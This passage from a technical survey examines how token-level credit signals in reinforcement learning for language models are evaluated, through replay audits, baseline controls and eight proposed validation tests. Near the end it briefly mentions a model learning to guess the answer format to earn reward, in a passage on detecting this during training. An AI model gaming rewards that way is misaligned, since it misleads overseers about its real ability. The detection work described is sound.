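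Larger changes to the weights were harmful. Lowering them towards 0.5 or zero made training collapse, and raising them towards 1.5 or 2 increased entropy with little benefit. Another test, this time computing the shift by revealing the right answer, replaced the sign of the advantage with the sign of the shift at strongly shifted tokens. This reversed the update for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the models were repeating words such as "the" and "but". This result is evidence against using the shift as signed credit. Reversing the update for the same share of tokens, chosen at random, would show how much of the damage came from these particular signs.

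### Reward for generic text

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, study what the self-distillation signal measures when the extra information is an answer, a test result or an error message. They assume that the model's predictions with and without this feedback fit one consistent probability distribution. Under this assumption, the shift at a token equals the change in the log-probability of the feedback. For a pass-or-fail verdict, that would be the change in the log-probability of success, which is closely related to credit. The shifts in the same direction under opposite verdicts suggest that real models can violate the assumption badly.

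Even if the assumption holds, a token can score highly for reasons unrelated to the problem. Shen and colleagues propose testing for this by swapping in a different problem while keeping the response and feedback fixed. If the model still assigns the token a high probability, the token's score was generic. In a coding example about binary strings, the original signal rewarded "import" and an opening phrase about solving the problem efficiently as strongly as the choice of algorithm. After they subtracted the generic part, the signal favoured words such as "swap" and "contiguous" and penalised "median", which belonged to a wrong approach.

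The training method CREDIT subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability given another problem in the batch. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of science questions and one test of tool use.

| Model | GRPO | Self-distillation | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |

The uncorrected signal already produced most of the improvement over GRPO, so a signal can raise accuracy substantially even when it mixes generic correlation with credit. Self-distillation also uses answers and expected tool calls during training, whereas GRPO uses only a score, and this extra information may explain much of the difference.

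A stronger correction lowered accuracy on coding problems, but this doesn't show that the generic part was useful credit. The correction also rewards wording that would be unlikely for other problems, and too much of that reward could favour odd text.

### Credit where the model hesitates

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPO, a method that weights tokens using the difference between the two highest next-token probabilities. It uses no information about how a particular token affected the outcome. In a trace with a positive advantage, a token with a difference of 0.3 or less gets four times the weight of one with a difference of at least 0.9. In a trace with a negative advantage, it gets a quarter of the other token's weight. The method then rescales the weights to average 1.

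In the running example, "So" and "Therefore" are equally likely, while the probability of "7" is 0.96 higher than that of "1". Because of this difference, MCPO would give the filler word four times the weight of the digit in a correct trace, even though the filler has zero credit and the digit has a little.

Accuracy still improved. Over five sets of training problems, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0% on six maths benchmarks with MCPO and 29.4% with GRPO. The 95% interval for the gain is 4.1 to 9.0 points. Liu and colleagues ran no control with random scores, so they say their results don't show that it matters which tokens get the credit.

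MCPO's answers averaged 3,275 tokens, while GRPO's averaged 1,208. Across the ten runs, accuracy and length were correlated at 0.87, and the two largest gains came where the GRPO model wrote unusually short answers. With 32 attempts per problem, MCPO's lead grew to 13.8 points. Broader exploration could produce this pattern, because a model that tries more varied approaches is more likely to succeed at least once. The weights may have encouraged exploration without identifying the tokens that earned the reward.

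### Rival explanations and their controls

One rival explanation for a better score is a change in step size. Lafuente-Mercado makes the weights in each trace sum to 1 to make total updates comparable across weighting schemes, and many other methods fix the average weight. But a fixed average doesn't fix the norm, or length, of the gradient, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) note about their own method in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*.

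Suppose 80% of the tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the rest are even choices between two words. The even choices supply nearly all of the gradient, since each gets a push of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for a likely token. With an average weight of 1, MCPO would give the even choices a weight of 2.5 in right traces and 0.29 in wrong ones. The gradient from right traces would be about 2.5 times as large as before, and the gradient from wrong traces less than a third as large. Adam would mostly cancel a uniform rescaling of the whole gradient, but not this change in the balance between right and wrong traces.

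*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured such a change directly. The method weights tokens by entropy rank within each trace and beat DAPO by 7.7 points on MATH500 over three seeds. The weighted updates moved the model's output probabilities up to 2.3 times as far in KL divergence as uniform ones did, although the parameters moved no further. After the same number of steps, the method had also trained on 2.1 times as many tokens, but it still led at equal training tokens, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

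Zhao and colleagues also replayed continuations, which gives better evidence than accuracy for what their weights mean. For two different tokens sampled at the same position, the typical difference in success varied little with entropy rank, except for a sharp peak in the top 0.25% of tokens. Entropy rank mostly indicated how often the model would choose a different token, and was a much weaker indicator of how much that choice affected success.

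Lower variance is another possible cause of a better score. Reducing the weight of tokens with large, noisy gradients can steady the update even if those tokens matter. But lower variance doesn't always help. When Shen and colleagues averaged their correction over 16 other problems instead of one, the standard deviation of the corrected signal fell from 1.10 to 0.97, but accuracy did not improve.

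Uneven weights might also regularise training, disturbing it enough to keep the model from converging too early on a narrow range of responses. The table lists a control for each rival explanation.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Changed step size | Uniform weights, scaled to match the gradient norm separately in right and wrong traces |
| Lower variance | Uniform weights with a larger batch, chosen to give the same variance |
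| Regularisation by uneven weights | Random weights with the same mean and spread, or the method's own weights shuffled within each trace |
| More exploration | A GRPO run with similar entropy and answer length |
| Emphasis in either direction helps | Inverted weights |
| Luck | Several seeds for both the training problems and the optimisation |

The random weights that Li and colleagues used as a control for OAR were uneven and also halved the average weight. *GAW-PO* (2026) separates these two effects in training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its weights on rejected tokens averaged 0.489. Giving every rejected token that weight instead lowered the score by 2.09 points, and using random weights with nearly the same average lowered it by 3.36 points. Reducing the overall weight therefore did not account for the whole improvement.

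Shuffling the weights is a stricter test, and DATC with shuffled weights scored below GRPO on all four measures that Hu and colleagues used. But if the original weights favoured tokens with large gradients, shuffling also shrinks the update, so norm matching is still needed.

Inverting token weights doesn't always hurt training. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) weights tokens by the model's confidence and improves accuracy on logic puzzles. Replacing each weight $w$ with $2-w$ gave about the same accuracy as GRPO. This is consistent with the algebra, since inverted weights preserve the average direction at each position if they stay positive and depend only on the preceding text.

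Several seeds are essential because the baseline's score can vary by more than the claimed gains. The five GRPO runs in the MCPO experiments differed only in their training problems, and their scores ranged from 24.7% to 34.7%. The best GRPO run scored higher than three of the five MCPO runs. Liu and colleagues trained both methods on the same problems in each comparison, and MCPO scored higher in all five, but a single run of each method on different problems could have shown a ten-point gain or a loss. They kept the optimisation seed fixed, so their interval doesn't include the variation it causes.

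A valid credit signal might also fail to raise benchmark scores. Apart from the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, replacing GRPO's uniform advantages with perfect credits would reduce the noise in the updates but leave the average update unchanged. With enough traces per prompt, the improvement could be too small to detect. When Khandoga and colleagues tried their masking weights on code, the best checkpoint passed 53.7% of problems, compared with 54.2% for plain DAPO. They suggest that correctness in code depends on many parts at once and that their arithmetic patterns miss loops and conditionals. Replaying the code from before and after the highest-scoring spans would test that explanation more directly than another training run.

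## Tests a token-credit signal should pass

Accuracy after training is only indirect evidence about a credit signal, so a few researchers have proposed checks on the signal itself. The most detailed are in Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which audits credit for an agent's steps rather than for tokens, though its reasoning applies to both. (A different Zhang wrote the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*.)

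### Matching the comparison to the claim

In the audit, every claim about a credit score needs a comparison that could prove that claim wrong. Suppose a score picks out one step of a failed run, and a different action at that step leads to success. This supports the claim that the new action helped. To support the claim that the score is good at finding steps worth changing, the audit must also show that changing the action at randomly chosen steps leads to success less often.

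The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working through household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. Haiyue Zhang took four steps from each of 43 recorded runs, 172 in all. At each step, the software restored the simulator to its earlier state, executed either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the agent finish the task. With $p$ for the success rate after an action, the measured effect of a step is

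$$A = p(\text{original}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(\text{alternative}_k)$$

This measure compares an action with four equally weighted alternatives, so it differs from credit measured against the agent's own average behaviour. Each action got 16 continuations. The whole measurement was then repeated with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

The table shows how well the first set of measurements agreed with the full second set as the number of continuations in the first set grew. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

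| Continuations per action in the first set | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.056 |

With more continuations, the estimated effects agreed much better, but their rankings agreed only slightly better. This is probably because a few steps with large effects produce the high Pearson correlation, while most effects are too small to rank. Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set were distinguishable from zero. Rankings within a single run were more stable, with a median correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was undefined for 14 of the 43 runs because all four steps tied in at least one set.

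Replay on this scale can therefore pick out a few important steps, but its ranking of all the steps is largely noise and so a poor standard for judging a credit score. The problem is probably worse for tokens, because a single token usually has a smaller effect than a whole action.

### Two credit scores and a rescue attempt

The audit covered two scores. The first, implicit credit, is adapted from a published hindsight method and depends on the probability the model assigns to each action when given the run's outcome. The second came from a 72-billion-parameter judge model that rated each step −1, 0 or +1.

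The judge's scores had a median within-run rank correlation of 0.11 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.17) with the results of an earlier replay that used three continuations per action. Implicit credit had a median of 0.02, and its interval included zero. Neither score did detectably better than one random shuffle of its own values. The deeper replay allowed a comparison in 13 runs. The judge's median correlation in those runs was 0.78, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.78.

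Even the judge's positive result may not show that it can assess individual steps. Haiyue Zhang notes that such agreement can come from the type of action or the stage of the run. If the judge tends to rate late steps higher and late steps tend to matter more, the rankings will agree even if the judge can't distinguish between steps at the same stage.

The rescue attempt used 30 failed runs. Each score selected its lowest-rated of the four steps. The first set of continuations determined which alternative action to take there, and the second set measured how often that action succeeded. A selector called "confidence" instead selected the step whose action had the lowest average log-probability per token. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with adjusted 95% intervals in brackets.

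| How the step was chosen | Success with the new action | Gain over repeating the original action | Gain over a random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 10.2% | +8.5 (0.6 to 20.6) | +3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Implicit credit | 10.2% | +8.5 (0.6 to 20.6) | +3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Judge | 10.4% | +5.0 (−0.2 to 13.5) | +3.5 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| Random | 6.9% | +3.1 (−1.7 to 11.7) | |

Much of implicit credit's gain over repeating the original action disappears when the comparison is with a random step given the same help in choosing an action, and the rest could be chance. Confidence and implicit credit chose the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so their matching results are little more than one finding.

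A later breakdown of the 8.5 points attributes 2.3 to choosing a better step than average. Another 3.8 would have been available at an average step, and the remaining 2.4 arose because the original action did unusually badly at the chosen steps. This breakdown divides up the total without establishing what caused each part. Only the 2.3 points are relevant to whether the score can locate the right step, and their interval includes zero.

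Choosing the new action by its success in replay also helped less on fresh data. In the original data, it beat taking the first alternative in the model's own order by 7.5 points. In a follow-up on the same 30 failures, where the score could be used to select any eligible step, the advantage was 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Several conditions changed at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

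A small training experiment was also inconclusive. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for six updates, one with scores that used the outcome and one with scores that did not. Afterward they solved 70 and 72 of 128 test tasks, down from 77 before training. In the run that used the outcome, only 7 of 96 groups varied in reward, so the scores had little chance to make a difference. Haiyue Zhang recommends that any claim about training also report how much opportunity the scores had to affect it.

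The audit used one simulator and a few runs, and its intervals are wide enough that the scores could still be useful. It is better evidence about which comparisons to make than about whether hindsight credit works.

### What to report, and how to catch an insensitive measure

According to Zhang's survey, researchers who run replay studies should say whether they fed the text back to the model, resumed its stored decoding state or restored an external environment. They should also list the hidden states and random seeds they restored, and repeat nominally identical replays to measure the noise floor.

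The survey combines these requirements with its rules on baselines and continuing models in a "CA-ID Card", a form on which researchers declare what they measured and what would refute it. A wrong sign, for example, invalidates the claim. The survey also ranks evidence in four tiers:

- reruns from a restored state
- causal comparisons of logged runs, under stated assumptions
- counterfactuals that depend on a model's predictions
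- scores that predict success or stand in for it

A claim should not go beyond its tier. Most token signals that take little compute belong in the lowest two tiers unless researchers calibrate them against replay. Nobody outside the survey has validated the card yet. Of the 42 papers that the survey audited in full, 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents include repeated training runs, although these papers were not a random sample.

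A measure can also look reliable merely because it responds to nothing. Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, therefore call for two-sided validation, which checks that a measure stays the same under changes that make no difference and responds to changes that do. In their tests on program code, one way of aligning two versions of a program removed differences due to harmless rewriting but also hid all eight failures in each of two test sets. A more careful alignment preserved every failure.

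They also studied a reward scheme that pairs an agent's tool calls with those in a reference solution. Sometimes several pairings are equally good, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule can decide whether training rewards or punishes a turn. Switching between tied pairings reversed the sign of some turn's credit in 14 of 20 affected groups. Under the settings in the public example code, this happened in 6 of 20 groups, and in none of 7 in the strictest subset.

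### Randomisation tests

Testing an explanation by scrambling what it is supposed to explain comes from image classification, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly led a network to its label. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained the network on randomly permuted labels.

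Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same saliency maps whatever the weights were, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues argue that researchers can safely reject a method for a given purpose if its output doesn't respond to a change that matters for that purpose. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the tests on other models.

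Plain gradients passed, but this is not evidence for token gradients. The gradient in those experiments is the derivative of a class score with respect to the input, while a token gradient is the derivative of a log-probability with respect to the model's parameters.

For two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomised. The absolute values still correlated with the original map, but the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero. This finding is more relevant to heat maps of traces, because a map that shows only absolute values can hide a change that would be obvious from the signs.

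### Eight tests for token signals

The last column of this table separates published tests from those inferred from the arguments above.

| Test | Procedure | Pass condition | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared comparison | State the baseline, the change to the trace, the continuing model and the checker | Another researcher could measure the same quantity | Published: Zhang's survey |
| Response to reward | Grade the traces with a checker that rewards something else, and recompute the signal | The pattern within a trace changes as replay under the new checker does | Inferred, with the random labels of Adebayo and colleagues as the model |
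| Correct sign | Compare signs at tokens with a clear replay effect, including harmful tokens in right traces and helpful ones in wrong traces | The signal is right more often than the sign of the trace's advantage | Published in part: Zhang's survey treats a wrong sign as a refutation; the comparison with the trace's sign is inferred |
| Agreement with replay | Measure credit in two independent sets of continuations, keeping one for evaluation only | Agreement with the held-out set exceeds the noise floor | Published in parts: Matteson for the noise floor, Haiyue Zhang for the independent sets |
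| Gain over simple features | Predict replay credit from position, entropy, token probability and token frequency, then add the signal | Predictions improve on new traces | Mostly inferred; Li and colleagues compared OAR with entropy |
| Stability under paraphrase | Reword a span without changing its meaning, then make an edit that does change it | The span's total credit follows replay in both cases | Inferred from the two-sided validation of Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar |
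| Correct sums | Add up the signal between points whose values replay has measured | Each sum matches the change in value | Inferred from the definition of credit |
| Omission from the loss | Repeat an update without the chosen tokens | The signal predicts how the model's behaviour changes | Adapted from the experiments of Cheng and colleagues |

A clear declaration can also limit what a paper claims. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) describes its token scores as a contrastive signal, "not a causal effect". Such a signal may still be useful for training, and readers don't need to judge it by how well it measures credit.

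**Response to reward.** A valid signal should follow the change in credit when a new checker rewards something different. For instance, if the checker accepted only decimals, the earlier choice between "1/2" and "0.5" would gain a lot of credit, so the signal should grow at that token. Changing the grade of one trace isn't enough for this test, because credit depends on the average outcome of many continuations and one misgraded trace should leave it unchanged. Swapping all the checker's ones and zeros isn't enough either, because that reverses the sign of every credit without changing its size. The test needs no new continuations, since the new checker can grade the ones that replay has already produced.

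**Correct sign.** A signal should give helpful tokens positive credit and harmful tokens negative credit. Correct traces contain more helpful tokens than chance would predict, so a signal can do better than chance by giving every token the sign of its trace's outcome. The informative cases are harmful tokens in correct traces and helpful tokens in incorrect ones. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) gives every token a nonnegative weight and takes the direction from the reward, so it must get all these cases wrong. It still trained models to roughly the same accuracy as GRPO with one eighth as many traces per prompt, so a signal can fail this test and be useful for training.

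**Agreement with replay.** Matteson's noise floor covers only noise from the software, whereas comparing independent sets of continuations also reveals sampling noise. If two equally noisy sets have a Pearson correlation of $r$, even a perfect signal can correlate with either of them at only about $\sqrt{r}$. At the 0.74 found in ALFWorld, this limit is 0.86, so a signal that correlates with replay at 0.43 is at half the maximum. Researchers should choose the tokens to test before they look at the held-out set, because the largest effects in the first set are large partly by chance.

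**Gain over simple features.** Suppose a signal and entropy each correlate at 0.3 with the size of replay credit, and at 0.8 with each other. After adjusting for entropy, the signal's correlation with credit falls to about 0.1, so entropy accounts for most of the original correlation. The test should also adjust for position, because agreement is easier late in a trace, and for word frequency. Rare words tend to have low probabilities, and many signals respond to low probabilities whether or not the words matter.

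**Stability under paraphrase.** If rewording a span leaves the chance of success unchanged, the span's total credit should stay the same. If an edit turns "102" into "112" and the model then usually fails, the total should fall sharply. The total is the change in value across the span, however many tokens the span contains. Comparing individual tokens instead would require matching old tokens to new ones, and the choice of matches could itself change the result.

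The paraphrase test also needs replay, because wording that means the same to a person can lead a model to continue differently. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea in training by changing the prompt while holding the response fixed, then reducing the credit of relatively unstable tokens. Its models outperformed those trained with GRPO, but this doesn't establish that the stable tokens were the ones that helped.

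**Correct sums.** The test has to use points inside a trace, because equal credit for every token already matches the total for the whole trace. In the earlier trace with a slip and a recovery, equal credit would give each of three equally long stretches +0.2, while the correct sums are +0.5, −0.7 and +0.8. If a signal has no natural unit, researchers can fit one scale factor to all the traces together, but not a separate factor to each. Measuring ten points in a 10,000-token trace with 190 continuations each takes about 9.5 million generated tokens, a thousandth of the number needed to measure every position.

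Integrated gradients, one of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested, produces attributions that sum to the model's output. This property does not establish whether the attributions also sum to a change in expected reward.

**Omission from the loss.** This test measures how the chosen tokens influence training by comparing an update that includes them in the loss with one that omits them. Both updates should start from the same checkpoint, batch and optimiser state, and the resulting models should be compared on new prompts. The loss should be divided by the same number in both updates, because a smaller divisor would give the remaining tokens more weight. Omitting a single token will usually have too small an effect to detect, so it is more practical to omit a group of high-scoring tokens and compare the effect with that of omitting a random group of the same size.

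Replay agreement tests whether a token helped to earn the reward. Omission is useful for overseeing training because it shows what the model learned from training on the token. A developer who suspects that a model is learning to guess the answer format would want both tests. Replay could show that the guess earns reward, and omission could show that training on the tokens in the guess makes the model guess on new problems too.

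### Applying the tests to gradient size

The size of the token gradient is a natural candidate for a credit signal because training computes the gradient anyway. At the logits, with a group advantage of $A$ and only two possible tokens, its length is

$$\sqrt{2}\,|A|\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the sampled token. With $|A| = 1$, this gives 0.71 for "So", 0.03 for "7" and 1.39 for "1", while their credits are 0, +0.012 and −0.588. The harmful digit correctly comes first, but the useless filler word ranks far above the helpful digit.

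| Test | Result for gradient size |
|---|---|
| Declared comparison | Fails for credit: the length involves no alternative token or edited text |
| Response to reward | Fails: the advantage multiplies every token's gradient in a trace equally |
| Correct sign | Fails: a length is never negative |
| Agreement with replay | Untested for tokens; evidence from segments is unfavourable |
| Gain over simple features | Fails at the logits; untested for the full gradient |
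| Stability under paraphrase | Untested; failure is likely |
| Correct sums | Fails |
| Omission from the loss | Passes in part: the length limits the effect but does not predict it |

The failure on reward is exact for a first update without clipping or a drift penalty.

The length also fails the sum test on every wrong trace from a problem that the model sometimes solves, because the credits there must add up to a negative number and a length can't be negative. Giving the length the sign of the trace's advantage isn't enough, because every token in the trace then gets the same sign. The signed version is still wrong wherever a token's credit has the opposite sign to the outcome, so it can't reproduce a fall in value in the middle of a right trace.

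The closest evidence on replay is Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparison of segments, where gradient size matched sampled continuations less closely than their own signal did. This counts against gradient size, but a segment can contain many tokens whose credits cancel. OAR-G's good recall in the swap test doesn't support gradient size, because OAR-G uses a different gradient.

The length of a token's gradient at the logits depends only on the next-token probabilities and the trace's advantage, so it can't improve a prediction that already makes full use of those. The gradient over all the parameters also depends on the model's activations, which might contain additional information.

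A paraphrase would probably expose another weakness. Replacing "So" with a connecting word that has probability 0.01 under the model would raise the push on the sampled token's logit from 0.5 to 0.99 times the advantage, but the credit would still be zero if the model succeeded equally often after either word.

Gradient size does best on omission, for a reason that follows from the formula for a plain gradient step. Leaving token $k$ out of the loss changes the log-probability of another token $j$ by an amount whose size is approximately

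$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,|A_k|\,|g_j\cdot g_k| \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{N}\,|A_k|\,\|g_j\|\,\|g_k\|$$

A token with a very small gradient can have only a little influence on the update. A large gradient does not guarantee a large effect on the behaviour in question, because it may point in a direction that hardly changes that behaviour. The limit on small-gradient tokens is also less useful with Adam, which can turn a tiny gradient into a full-sized step for a parameter that receives little other signal.
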